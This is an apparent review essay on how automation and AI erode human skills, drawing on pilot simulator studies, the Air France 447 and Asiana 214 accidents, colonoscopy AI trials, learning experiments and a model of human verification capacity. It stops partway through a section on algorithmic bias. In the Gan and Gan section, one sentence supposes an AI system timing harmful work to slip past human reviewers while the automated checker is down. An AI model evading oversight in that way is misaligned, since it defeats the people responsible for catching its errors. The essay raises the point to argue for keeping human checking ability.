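Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. In one part of the test, the pilots flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only two said they ever practised this way, but the group mostly did well. While arriving at the airport, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and from the assigned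 altitude five times in 48. With everything switched on, they had made no course errors and one altitude error, and the differences were not statistically significant.

In another part of the study, the pilots navigated by radio beacons without the flight computer. All 16 had learned to do this in training, and none still practised it. Nearly all tuned in the beacon and flew to it correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of the flight. Four read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

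The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. When an altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 of the 16 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their altitude. Later, all the airspeed readings became false, and 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power, and half of the 16 set off the warning at least four times.

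Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so nobody knows how well the pilots would have done when fresh from training. The pilots made more mistakes in navigating than in steering, but navigating by beacon may simply be harder. The researchers had also told the co-pilot not to point out problems, although a real co-pilot would.

The strongest hint that disuse was to blame is that pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). An experimenter measured mind-wandering by asking the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. The researchers suggest that the pilots whose minds wandered more had got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer flew, and had lost their mental skills as a result. But easily distracted people might do worse on any test, however much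 they had practised.

### How much recent practice matters

Manual flying skills do seem to decline, though less dramatically. Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 pilots from one airline in a Boeing 737 simulator for the doctoral thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, whose main study was published as a journal article in 2010. The pilots had to approach a runway in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, then abandon the landing because of low cloud.

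The pilots had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand in the previous month. Those who had flown more held their airspeed more steadily during the test (r = 0.44), and recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in steadiness. Total flying hours did not predict performance. Pilots who had spent years on older, less automated airliners moved the controls somewhat differently but did not follow the approach any more accurately.

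The thesis compared recent practice with about 70 measures of performance and found 12 significant links, while chance alone would produce about four. So the effect is probably real, but some of the links may be flukes. Pilots who had practiced more did not stay closer to the glide path, the slope that leads down to the runway. Pilots also have some choice about when to fly by hand, so the better ones may do it more often.

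Long-haul pilots get far less practice than short-haul pilots because they make fewer landings. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared the two groups at a European airline, which picked 126 pilots at random rather than asking for volunteers. The pilots flew an approach to Munich by hand in gusty wind and low cloud. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. A pilot's fleet predicted accuracy better than anything else measured, including years since flight school and total flying hours.

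*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reanalysed the same flights. Short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous month, while long-haul pilots had made two to four. Age is unlikely to explain the long-haul pilots' poorer results, since short-haul captains were 43 on average and long-haul first officers only 36.

However, the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the much heavier A340. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, which makes the aircraft a less likely explanation for the gap but doesn't rule it out. Long-haul pilots were also less likely to keep correcting their height on the way down (57% of cases, compared with 78%) and more likely to leave a steady deviation uncorrected. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a more relaxed way of flying, although the researchers had told all the pilots to be as accurate as possible.

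In Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues' *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, seven of 27 long-haul captains flew outside the limits allowed in a licence test, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. But the captains were 20 years older on average, and the first officers had recently practised manual flying in the simulator.

Pilots may not know how much their manual skills have declined. In Ebbatson's study, 77% thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had worsened these skills. But in a 2008 study by Michael Gillen, which Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues summarise, pilots overrated their flying and performed below the certification standard.

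### Change in the same person

All these studies of automation compare different pilots at one point in time. Mengelkoch's group tested the same people twice, but those people had stopped flying altogether. To show that automation itself erodes skill, researchers would have to follow pilots for years, for example by testing them before and after a move from short-haul to long-haul. They would also need a similar group who stayed on short-haul, because people change with age.

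In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot, of McGill University in Canada, reported a small study of this kind on satellite navigation. They tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. The more those 13 had used satellite navigation in between, the more their spatial memory had declined. Some people used it more than others, but not because they thought they had a poor sense of direction, which makes it less likely that poor navigators simply relied on it more. But 13 people is a very small sample, and the researchers could not control who used satellite navigation.

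The result fits what happened to Casner's pilots. An airliner's flight computer, like a car's satellite navigation, tracks the position and gives the next turn, so the person no longer has to work them out. Someone can follow directions every day without practising navigation.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took 23 months to recover the flight recorders. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs what happened. (The BEA is France's air accident investigation authority.)

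The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The flight controls also changed to a mode that no longer prevented a stall.

The pilots now had to fly by hand at an altitude where airliners almost always fly on autopilot. For the moment, this meant keeping the wings level and holding a suitable nose angle and engine power. They also had to recognise that the airspeed readings were unreliable and follow the procedure for that. Correct speeds returned to the displays within about a minute.

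The pilot at the controls overcorrected the aircraft's roll and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled in less than a minute. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had switched off, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

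The investigators' findings point mostly to a skill that the co-pilots had never learned, rather than one they had lost. The co-pilots had no training in manual flying at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. The BEA did write that the usual training limits pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills", but it had no earlier measurement of these two pilots' flying, so it couldn't show that either had got worse.

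The cockpit also made the problem harder to understand. The crew received no message that the measured speeds disagreed. The flight director's steering bars disappeared and came back several times, and may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. Worse, the stall warning cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings it depended on. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose back up, which silenced it.

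Other crews that lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false, so the BEA thought another crew might well fail to react to the first warning. Casner's pilots, who also faced false airspeeds, lowered the nose when the warning sounded, but many had trouble working out what was wrong.

The accident is still evidence that automation can erode a profession's skills. Because the autopilot flies the cruise, new pilots get no routine practice at flying by hand at high altitude. A profession can lose a skill between generations in this way, as Bainbridge described in automated plants, even if no individual forgets it.

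### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul came in too low and too slowly at San Francisco and struck a seawall in front of the runway. Three of its 291 passengers died and 49 other people were seriously injured, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The electronic signal that normally guides aircraft down the glide path was out of service, so the pilots had to judge their descent by looking out of the window. They also had to monitor their speed, which the autothrottle usually controls by adjusting engine power. However, the 777's autothrottle does not hold the speed in every mode. *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* reports that the pilots failed to notice that their own actions had reduced power to idle. By the time they realised they should abandon the landing, the aircraft could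 no longer climb away, according to Flight Safety Foundation.

The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the approach and failing to monitor the airspeed. In a statement reproduced by World Airline News (2014), the board added that the automatic systems were complex and that the crew misunderstood them. The Christian Science Monitor's *NTSB* reports that the board also criticised Boeing's training materials for not making clear when the autothrottle stops holding the speed. RecallCheck's *BOEING 777-200ER* reprints other contributing factors, including poor training in visual approaches, poor supervision by the instructor in the cockpit, and fatigue.

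This is only weak evidence of lost skill. Pilots don't forget how to read an airspeed display, and this crew probably didn't watch it closely because they thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed. That is closer to complacency and confusion about what the machine was doing. According to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*, the NTSB did not attribute the mistakes to a lack of competence.

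Lack of practice may still have played a part. A pilot who regularly sets the power herself would probably find it odd to leave the engines at idle so close to the ground. The NTSB evidently saw some connection, because it recommended that Asiana give its pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. But the board's criticism of the training suggests that the pilot may never have properly learned to judge a descent by eye either.

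### What regulators did

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had raised the issue in January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash. It issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let their pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, because an analysis of flight data had found more errors in manual handling. The alert was only advice, but later that year the FAA adopted binding training rules, with a 2019 deadline for the new exercises. Airline pilots now have to practise full stalls, unreliable airspeed, and hand-flown arrivals and departures in a simulator. In November 2022, the FAA issued an advisory circular on managing the flight path, which covers manual flying and the monitoring of automation but is not binding in itself.

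The stall and airspeed exercises address the gap in training that the Air France investigators found. General encouragement to fly by hand is less well targeted, because the pilots in Casner's study were already fairly good at it. A pilot who steers by hand but follows the flight director and the map still leaves most of the mental work to the computer. Casner and colleagues recommended practising navigation and fault diagnosis more often, and thought ordinary computer-based simulators might be good enough for this.

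Encouraging pilots to fly by hand can't do much for a long-haul pilot who makes three landings a month. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggested extra training for these crews, or moving them between long-haul and short-haul flights more often. Practising on passenger flights also has risks. Pilots told Ebbatson that they were in a "catch 22", because flying by hand increased their workload and the chance of straying off course, while leaving the automation on let their skills decay.

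### Safer flights with rustier pilots

Flying has become much safer, even if automation makes pilots worse at it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated in 2024 that the risk of death in commercial aviation had fallen from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, weather forecasts and training contributed to this, so automation can't explain all of the improvement. But when the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, presented the findings on Asiana, he said, in remarks quoted by Aerospace News, "Automation has made aviation safer", though he added that the human must still be "the boss".

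Automation can make flying safer even as pilots lose skill, because it also reduces how often a flight depends on that skill. Suppose that, without automation, one flight in 1,000 involves a situation in which only skilful flying can prevent a crash, and that well-practised pilots fail in one such situation in 1,000. There will be one crash per million flights. Now suppose automation handles most of these situations, so that only one flight in 100,000 depends on the pilot's skill, but pilots are so out of practice that they fail one time in 100. There will be one crash per ten million flights, a tenth of the earlier rate, even though pilots are ten times more likely to fail when they are needed.

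The safety record therefore doesn't show that skill loss is harmless. If pilots in the automated aircraft were as good as their predecessors, there would be one crash per 100 million flights instead of ten, so nine out of ten crashes would be due to lost skill. Investigators would find poor flying behind most accidents even as accidents became rarer.

The benefit also depends on how often pilots have to take over from the automation. When their skills have declined this much, the automated aircraft is safer only if they have to handle a dangerous situation less than once in 10,000 flights. If they had to do so once in 1,000 flights, as they do in the aircraft without automation, there would be ten times as many crashes as before.

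## Skill loss among people who work with AI

Airline pilots usually learn to fly manually before they rely on an autopilot for most of the flying. Many people now start using AI earlier, while they are still learning the job. If someone does badly when the AI is switched off, she may have lost a skill, which is deskilling. She may never have acquired it, because the AI did the work that would have taught her. Or she may still have the skill but not be using it, perhaps because she is used to waiting for the AI to point things out.

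A single test can't show whether someone has stopped using a skill, lost it or never learned it, but the remedy depends on which is true. Someone who has only stopped using it should recover fairly quickly once the AI is gone. Someone who has lost it needs practice, and someone who never learned it needs teaching. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is the easiest of these harms to detect, because a person's earlier results show what she used to be able to do. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier results to compare with her current ones.

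### Fewer growths found in Poland

The most discussed evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI software can analyse the video as she works and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

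Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a trial, so the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction.

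The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

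The main worry is that the mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues note that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should if anything have raised the detection rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger, and the reason for the procedure was unknown for more than a third of them. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for factors they had not recorded.

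They also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and a doctor who hurries will find less even if her skill is intact. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that inspection time could have a large effect on detection.

The results of procedures with AI fit two explanations. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Their skills may have declined, with the software only partly making up for the decline. It is also possible that the later patients had fewer adenomas and the software gave an ordinary benefit, raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%.

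*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that the study's other results are hard to reconcile with real skill loss, since neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The number per procedure is weak evidence for this argument, because it fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth and roughly the same proportion as the detection rate, and the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but these are usually larger, so a less attentive doctor might still see them.

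A better reason for doubt is that in patients who had at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.91 before and 1.92 after. Doctors who overlook more growths should also find fewer in patients who have several, so the steady average suggests that the patients changed. However, the average is too imprecise to rule out a moderate decline in the doctors' skill.

The result also depends heavily on a few people. Detection by the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while detection by the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women so much more. Unusually high rates often fall back towards the average without any outside cause, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why the centres with the highest rates declined most.

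Even if the doctors did get worse, they probably still had the skill but used it less. They were still doing nearly half of their diagnostic procedures without AI, and three months is a short time to forget something after 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on.

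### No lasting change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. (Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.)

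The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The change from the first period to the last was not significant (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.12).

The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. The rise from the first period to the last may not reflect lasting improvement, because three of the seven, whose rates had been below average from the start, did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last period. Once the researchers allowed for who did the procedures, the odds ratio between the two periods was 1.03, or practically no change. These doctors had also gained about a year and a half of experience since the first period, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

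The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. An odds ratio of 0.76, the bottom of the Norwegian interval, would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. An odds ratio of 0.89, the top of the Polish interval, would mean a fall from 28.4% to only about 26%. An odds ratio of 0.8 lies within both intervals. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a difference at least this large between the results about 7% of the time.

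The two studies also measured different things. The Polish researchers counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size, while the Norwegians counted polyps that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm. AI helps most with small growths. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, it raised detection of adenomas of 5 mm or less by about seven percentage points and of those between 6 and 9 mm by about five. If doctors who are used to AI start to miss the tiniest growths, the Norwegian measure would hardly show it. The Norwegian study also included patients with inflammatory bowel disease (about 13% of the total), whom the Polish study excluded.

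The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI, in which case they couldn't have become dependent on it. The AI didn't help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If reliance on AI is a habit that wears off, a decline would appear in Poland and fade in Norway. The experienced Norwegians did an average of 174 procedures each in the last period, so a doctor who needed 20 to get used to searching without AI again would barely affect the result. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors still had the skill but weren't using it.

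AI may make experienced doctors less attentive on the days they work without it, but this remains a guess because nobody has tested the same doctors both ways. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and with 19 doctors in one and 13 in the other, a few unusual individuals can sway the result. There is no good evidence yet that AI does lasting damage to experienced doctors' skill.

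### Learning with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers can assign learners to use it at random.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested programmers on Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year (InfoQ, 2026). Some participants completed two coding tasks with an AI assistant and others without, and then all took a quiz. Anthropic, where the research was done, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

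The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or working out why a program fails. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* gives a likely reason. People without AI ran into three times as many errors during the tasks and had to fix them, so they got more practice. The AI users came away less able to check the kind of code the AI had written for them, although they hadn't lost an existing skill, since none of them knew Trio beforehand.

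*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute maths sessions in about 50 classrooms. Some students practised with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and some without AI. All of them then took an exam without help.

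Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the exam, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, puts the loss at 0.19 standard deviations, which would place the average student who practised with GPT-4 at about the 42nd percentile of those who practised alone. Students with the version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems but did about as well on the exam as those without AI, so doing better in practice did not mean students had learned more.

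Using AI during training isn't necessarily harmful. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that colonoscopy trainees who learned with AI later did better when working independently than those trained conventionally. The study is weak evidence because it included only six doctors and relied on existing records. Still, AI that draws a box around a polyp may teach a trainee what polyps look like, whereas AI that supplies a finished program can leave the user with nothing to work out.

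### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

Within Shen and Tamkin's AI group, programmers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The highest scores, averaging 86%, came from people who had the AI generate code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. These patterns are only suggestive, because each is based on a few people who chose how to use the assistant. The more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

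Bastani and colleagues provide better evidence because they randomly assigned people to get hints or to have access to answers. Withholding the answers removed nearly all of the harm. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, had similar results. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, but how much reasoning they still did themselves mattered more than how often they asked.

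In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people took fewer answers from the AI when feedback prompted them to think about how they were using it. On a later test without AI, they scored about the same as people who had never had it, so the feedback, like the hints, avoided the harm but added no benefit. However, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students learned more with AI that their teachers had designed.

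*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) offers an explanation that links learning to complacency. It models people who practise judging whether evidence supports a claim, with an AI's verdict in front of them, and read a correct explanation afterwards. In the model, people strengthen their memory of the relevant rule much more when they check the evidence themselves than when they just accept the verdict and read the explanation. People check less when they believe the AI is reliable, so they could learn less from an AI that is always right than from one that sometimes errs.

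The model also describes how this belief changes. If an AI's maker states its reliability as ρ, and a user has since seen m correct verdicts out of n, her new estimate is

(κρ + m)/(κ + n),

where κ is the number of verdicts that the maker's statement is worth to her. With κ = 20, someone who hears that the AI is right 90% of the time and then sees 80 correct verdicts in a row will put its reliability at 98%. A warning that the AI makes mistakes therefore loses its force if she never sees one. So far Trattner has only simulated the theory, and it may not suit beginners, who often learn well by studying worked answers. But if it is right, people who stop checking a machine also give up the practice that keeps them able to check it.

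### Studies that last months

Most experiments on learning with AI last a single session. De Jong (2026) warns in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that such experiments can't show how months of use affect a professional's judgement. A programmer who learns little about a library in one afternoon may pick it up over the following weeks, or keep delegating to AI and never learn it.

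*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises the longest study of learning so far, a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that uses 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils. After pupils took up AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. Pupils at the Turkish school showed the same pattern over a much shorter period. But the Chinese pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those who were starting to struggle may have been more likely to turn to it.

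Studies of adults are smaller. Trattner describes one by Rani and colleagues in which people discussed claims with an AI over four weeks. Their judgement improved while they used the AI, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell during the month. There was no comparison group, so they may just have become bored. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed people at a German institute three times in six months and found that they became less confident that they could prove AI-assisted answers correct. The survey provides very little evidence about skill, because each round had only 21 to 36 volunteers, some of them different people, and there was no comparison group.

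Other long studies found no general decline. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which doctors' detection of adenomas without AI held steady after their hospital introduced AI. De Jong mentions research that followed chess players over time and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they used the AI's feedback. No randomised study has yet followed working professionals for a year or more.

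### Better machines and weaker checkers

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model what happens to people's ability to check for errors when an employer has to pay to maintain it. The organisation in their model needs to catch a particular kind of error, such as a fault in a software update. It can use basic evidence that anyone could use, the skill of its staff, and an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable.

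The model measures people's ability to tell faulty cases from sound ones by an index called d′:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases wrongly flagged)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. The model assumes that the different sources of evidence add up when d′ is squared:

d′² = basic evidence + staff skill + checker

Suppose the staff, working alone, catch 50% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound cases. Their d′ is 1.645, and its square is 2.71. Untrained people would have a squared d′ of 0.25, so the staff's skill accounts for the other 2.46. Adding a checker with a squared d′ of 6.25 brings the total to 8.96 and d′ to 2.99, so the staff catch 91% of errors while still wrongly flagging 5% of sound cases.

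Skill fades unless people use it. A fixed share of it survives each period, and practice and training add more. People work more slowly by hand, so the organisation weighs the time lost to practice against the errors it prevents. When the checker is better, extra skill prevents fewer errors, and the organisation has less reason to have people practise. On the figures above, one extra unit of skill would raise detection from 50% to 61% without a checker, but only from 99.6% to 99.7% with the strongest checker that Gan and Gan consider.

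Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in their checkers. The table shows the share of errors each organisation catches while its checker works, and the share it catches once the checker fails after a long period without trouble.

| Checker | Working | When it fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
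| Strongest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

In the model, staff lose skill even though their managers aren't complacent. The managers foresee the loss and bear all the harm from every error, but they accept the loss because it is cheaper on average. Over the long run, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. If managers bear only part of the harm, they let their staff lose even more skill. With the middle checker, staff catch 50% of errors when the checker fails if managers bear all the harm, but only 23% if managers bear 30% of it.

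A good average is less reassuring if errors don't occur at random. Gan and Gan find that even the organisation with the strongest checker misses 78.5% of errors when that checker fails, and they point out that an attacker would wait for such a failure. The same would apply to an AI system trying to get harmful work past its human reviewers.

Retraining after the failure comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose a task requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff need to start at a skill level of 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, to still be good enough at the fourth decision.

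These figures are invented, and a "period" has no fixed length. Some tools make expert judgement more useful, in which case a better checker could encourage an organisation to keep its experts. The model also assumes that people know when the checker has failed, although most participants in the heart-sound experiment didn't notice.

More practically, the model offers a way to measure what people can still do unaided. An organisation would plant known errors among cases it had already verified, then test its staff with and without the checker. It would count false alarms as well as misses, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. Repeating the test would show how fast skill fades, and scoring the checker alone on the same cases would show whether it had got worse. If people using the checker score lower than the sum of their unaided score and the checker's, they may be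 deferring to it, or both may be relying on the same evidence.

A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases wouldn't be precise enough, because the standard error of d′² is about 0.8 and the middle organisation would lose only 0.37 in one period without practice. Detecting that loss would take many more cases, longer gaps between tests or results from many people. To find out whether the checker causes the decline, Gan and Gan propose introducing it to teams in random order, so that teams still waiting for it serve as the comparison group that both colonoscopy studies lacked.

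### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skill loss is harmless. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call what happened in the Polish study "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to something else. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths she finds. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this with the use of calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading.

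People who practise without a helpful tool to maintain a skill work more slowly and may make more mistakes. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another good checker or if the work can wait. For example, a clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy if its software breaks down, but a pilot can delay a landing only briefly.

The usual argument against letting people lose a skill to AI is that they must still be able to judge its output. How much skill this takes depends on the type of error. To reject a box that the AI has drawn around a harmless fold, a doctor only has to be able to tell a fold from a polyp. To catch an omission error, where the AI has drawn no box around a polyp, she has to search the bowel herself, which is the skill the AI was supposed to make unnecessary. Levartovsky and Kopylov, who also wrote to the journal about the Polish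 study, fear that doctors will look for the AI's marks instead of polyps, and so miss growths the software doesn't recognise.

Programmers face a similar problem. They can probably forget the exact commands of a library without much harm if an AI will supply them, but someone still has to understand why a program fails. People may learn to judge code mainly by writing it, as the participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who fixed their own errors seem to have done. If so, programmers can't stop writing code and still keep the ability to review it.

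People who work with AI may not have to learn judgement through routine work. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught particular skills better than traditional clinical training. An employer could let the AI do the routine work and teach judgement separately, if the exercises cover the kinds of cases people will meet.

A skill can be worth keeping even if AI is better at it. Suppose a doctor searching for herself finds 80% of growths and the AI finds 90%. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 2 growths in 100, compared with 10 if she stops searching and relies on the growths the AI marks. In practice, both will tend to miss the same difficult growths, so her search adds less than this. If she would miss nearly everything the AI misses, she can stop searching with little harm to her patients.

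## How people take on the biases of an algorithm

A person who follows an algorithm's wrong advice may still judge well without it, but one who has taken on the algorithm's bias makes the same error even when there is no advice to follow. If working with an AI has taught a doctor to miss the same growths it misses, her own search adds less to the AI's.

Several experiments since 2023 suggest that people can take on an algorithm's biases within minutes. Some of these experiments tested what people thought for themselves, but others recorded only whether people agreed with a recommendation on the screen, and that agreement may end as soon as the recommendations stop.

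### Slightly sad faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the main evidence, from a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces in each group were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of about three percentage points.

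This bias was already fading. People answered "sad" 56.7% of the time in the first quarter of the session and 51.9% after that, so more than half of the bias came from the first 25 groups each person saw.

The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on all 5,000 answers. When they gave it 300 new groups of faces, again half of them sadder, it classified 65.3% as sad, so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15.

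Next, 50 new people judged 150 groups on their own. They answered "sad" 49.9% of the time, so they had no overall bias. They then judged 300 more groups, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. They did so in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed.

The first answers matter more because people gave them before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so a change in them reflects a change in people's own judgement. "Sad" made up 50.7% of first answers in the first 50 groups and 61.4% in the last 50, with an average of 56.3%.

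The participants had no bias left by the time they encountered the network, and then acquired one that came largely from other people's first few minutes at the task. Glickman and Sharot say that the network amplified people's bias, which describes the whole chain well but not what happened to these participants.

### Why the network exaggerated the bias

The network's bias toward sad faces came from the human answers used to train it. When the researchers trained it on the correct answers instead, it was right 96% of the time and had a bias of only one point. It exaggerated people's bias because it gave the more likely answer for each group instead of reproducing the mix of answers people had given.

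Suppose a network can sort 100 groups of faces into 35 that look sad, 35 that look happy and 30 that it can't place. In its training examples, people answered "sad" for 70% of the sad-looking groups, 36% of the happy-looking ones and 53% of the uncertain ones. That comes to 53 "sad" answers in 100. To match people's answers as often as possible, the network should answer "sad" for every sad-looking group and "happy" for every happy-looking one. It should also answer "sad" for all 30 uncertain groups, because people answered "sad" slightly more often for those. It therefore answers "sad" 65 times in 100.

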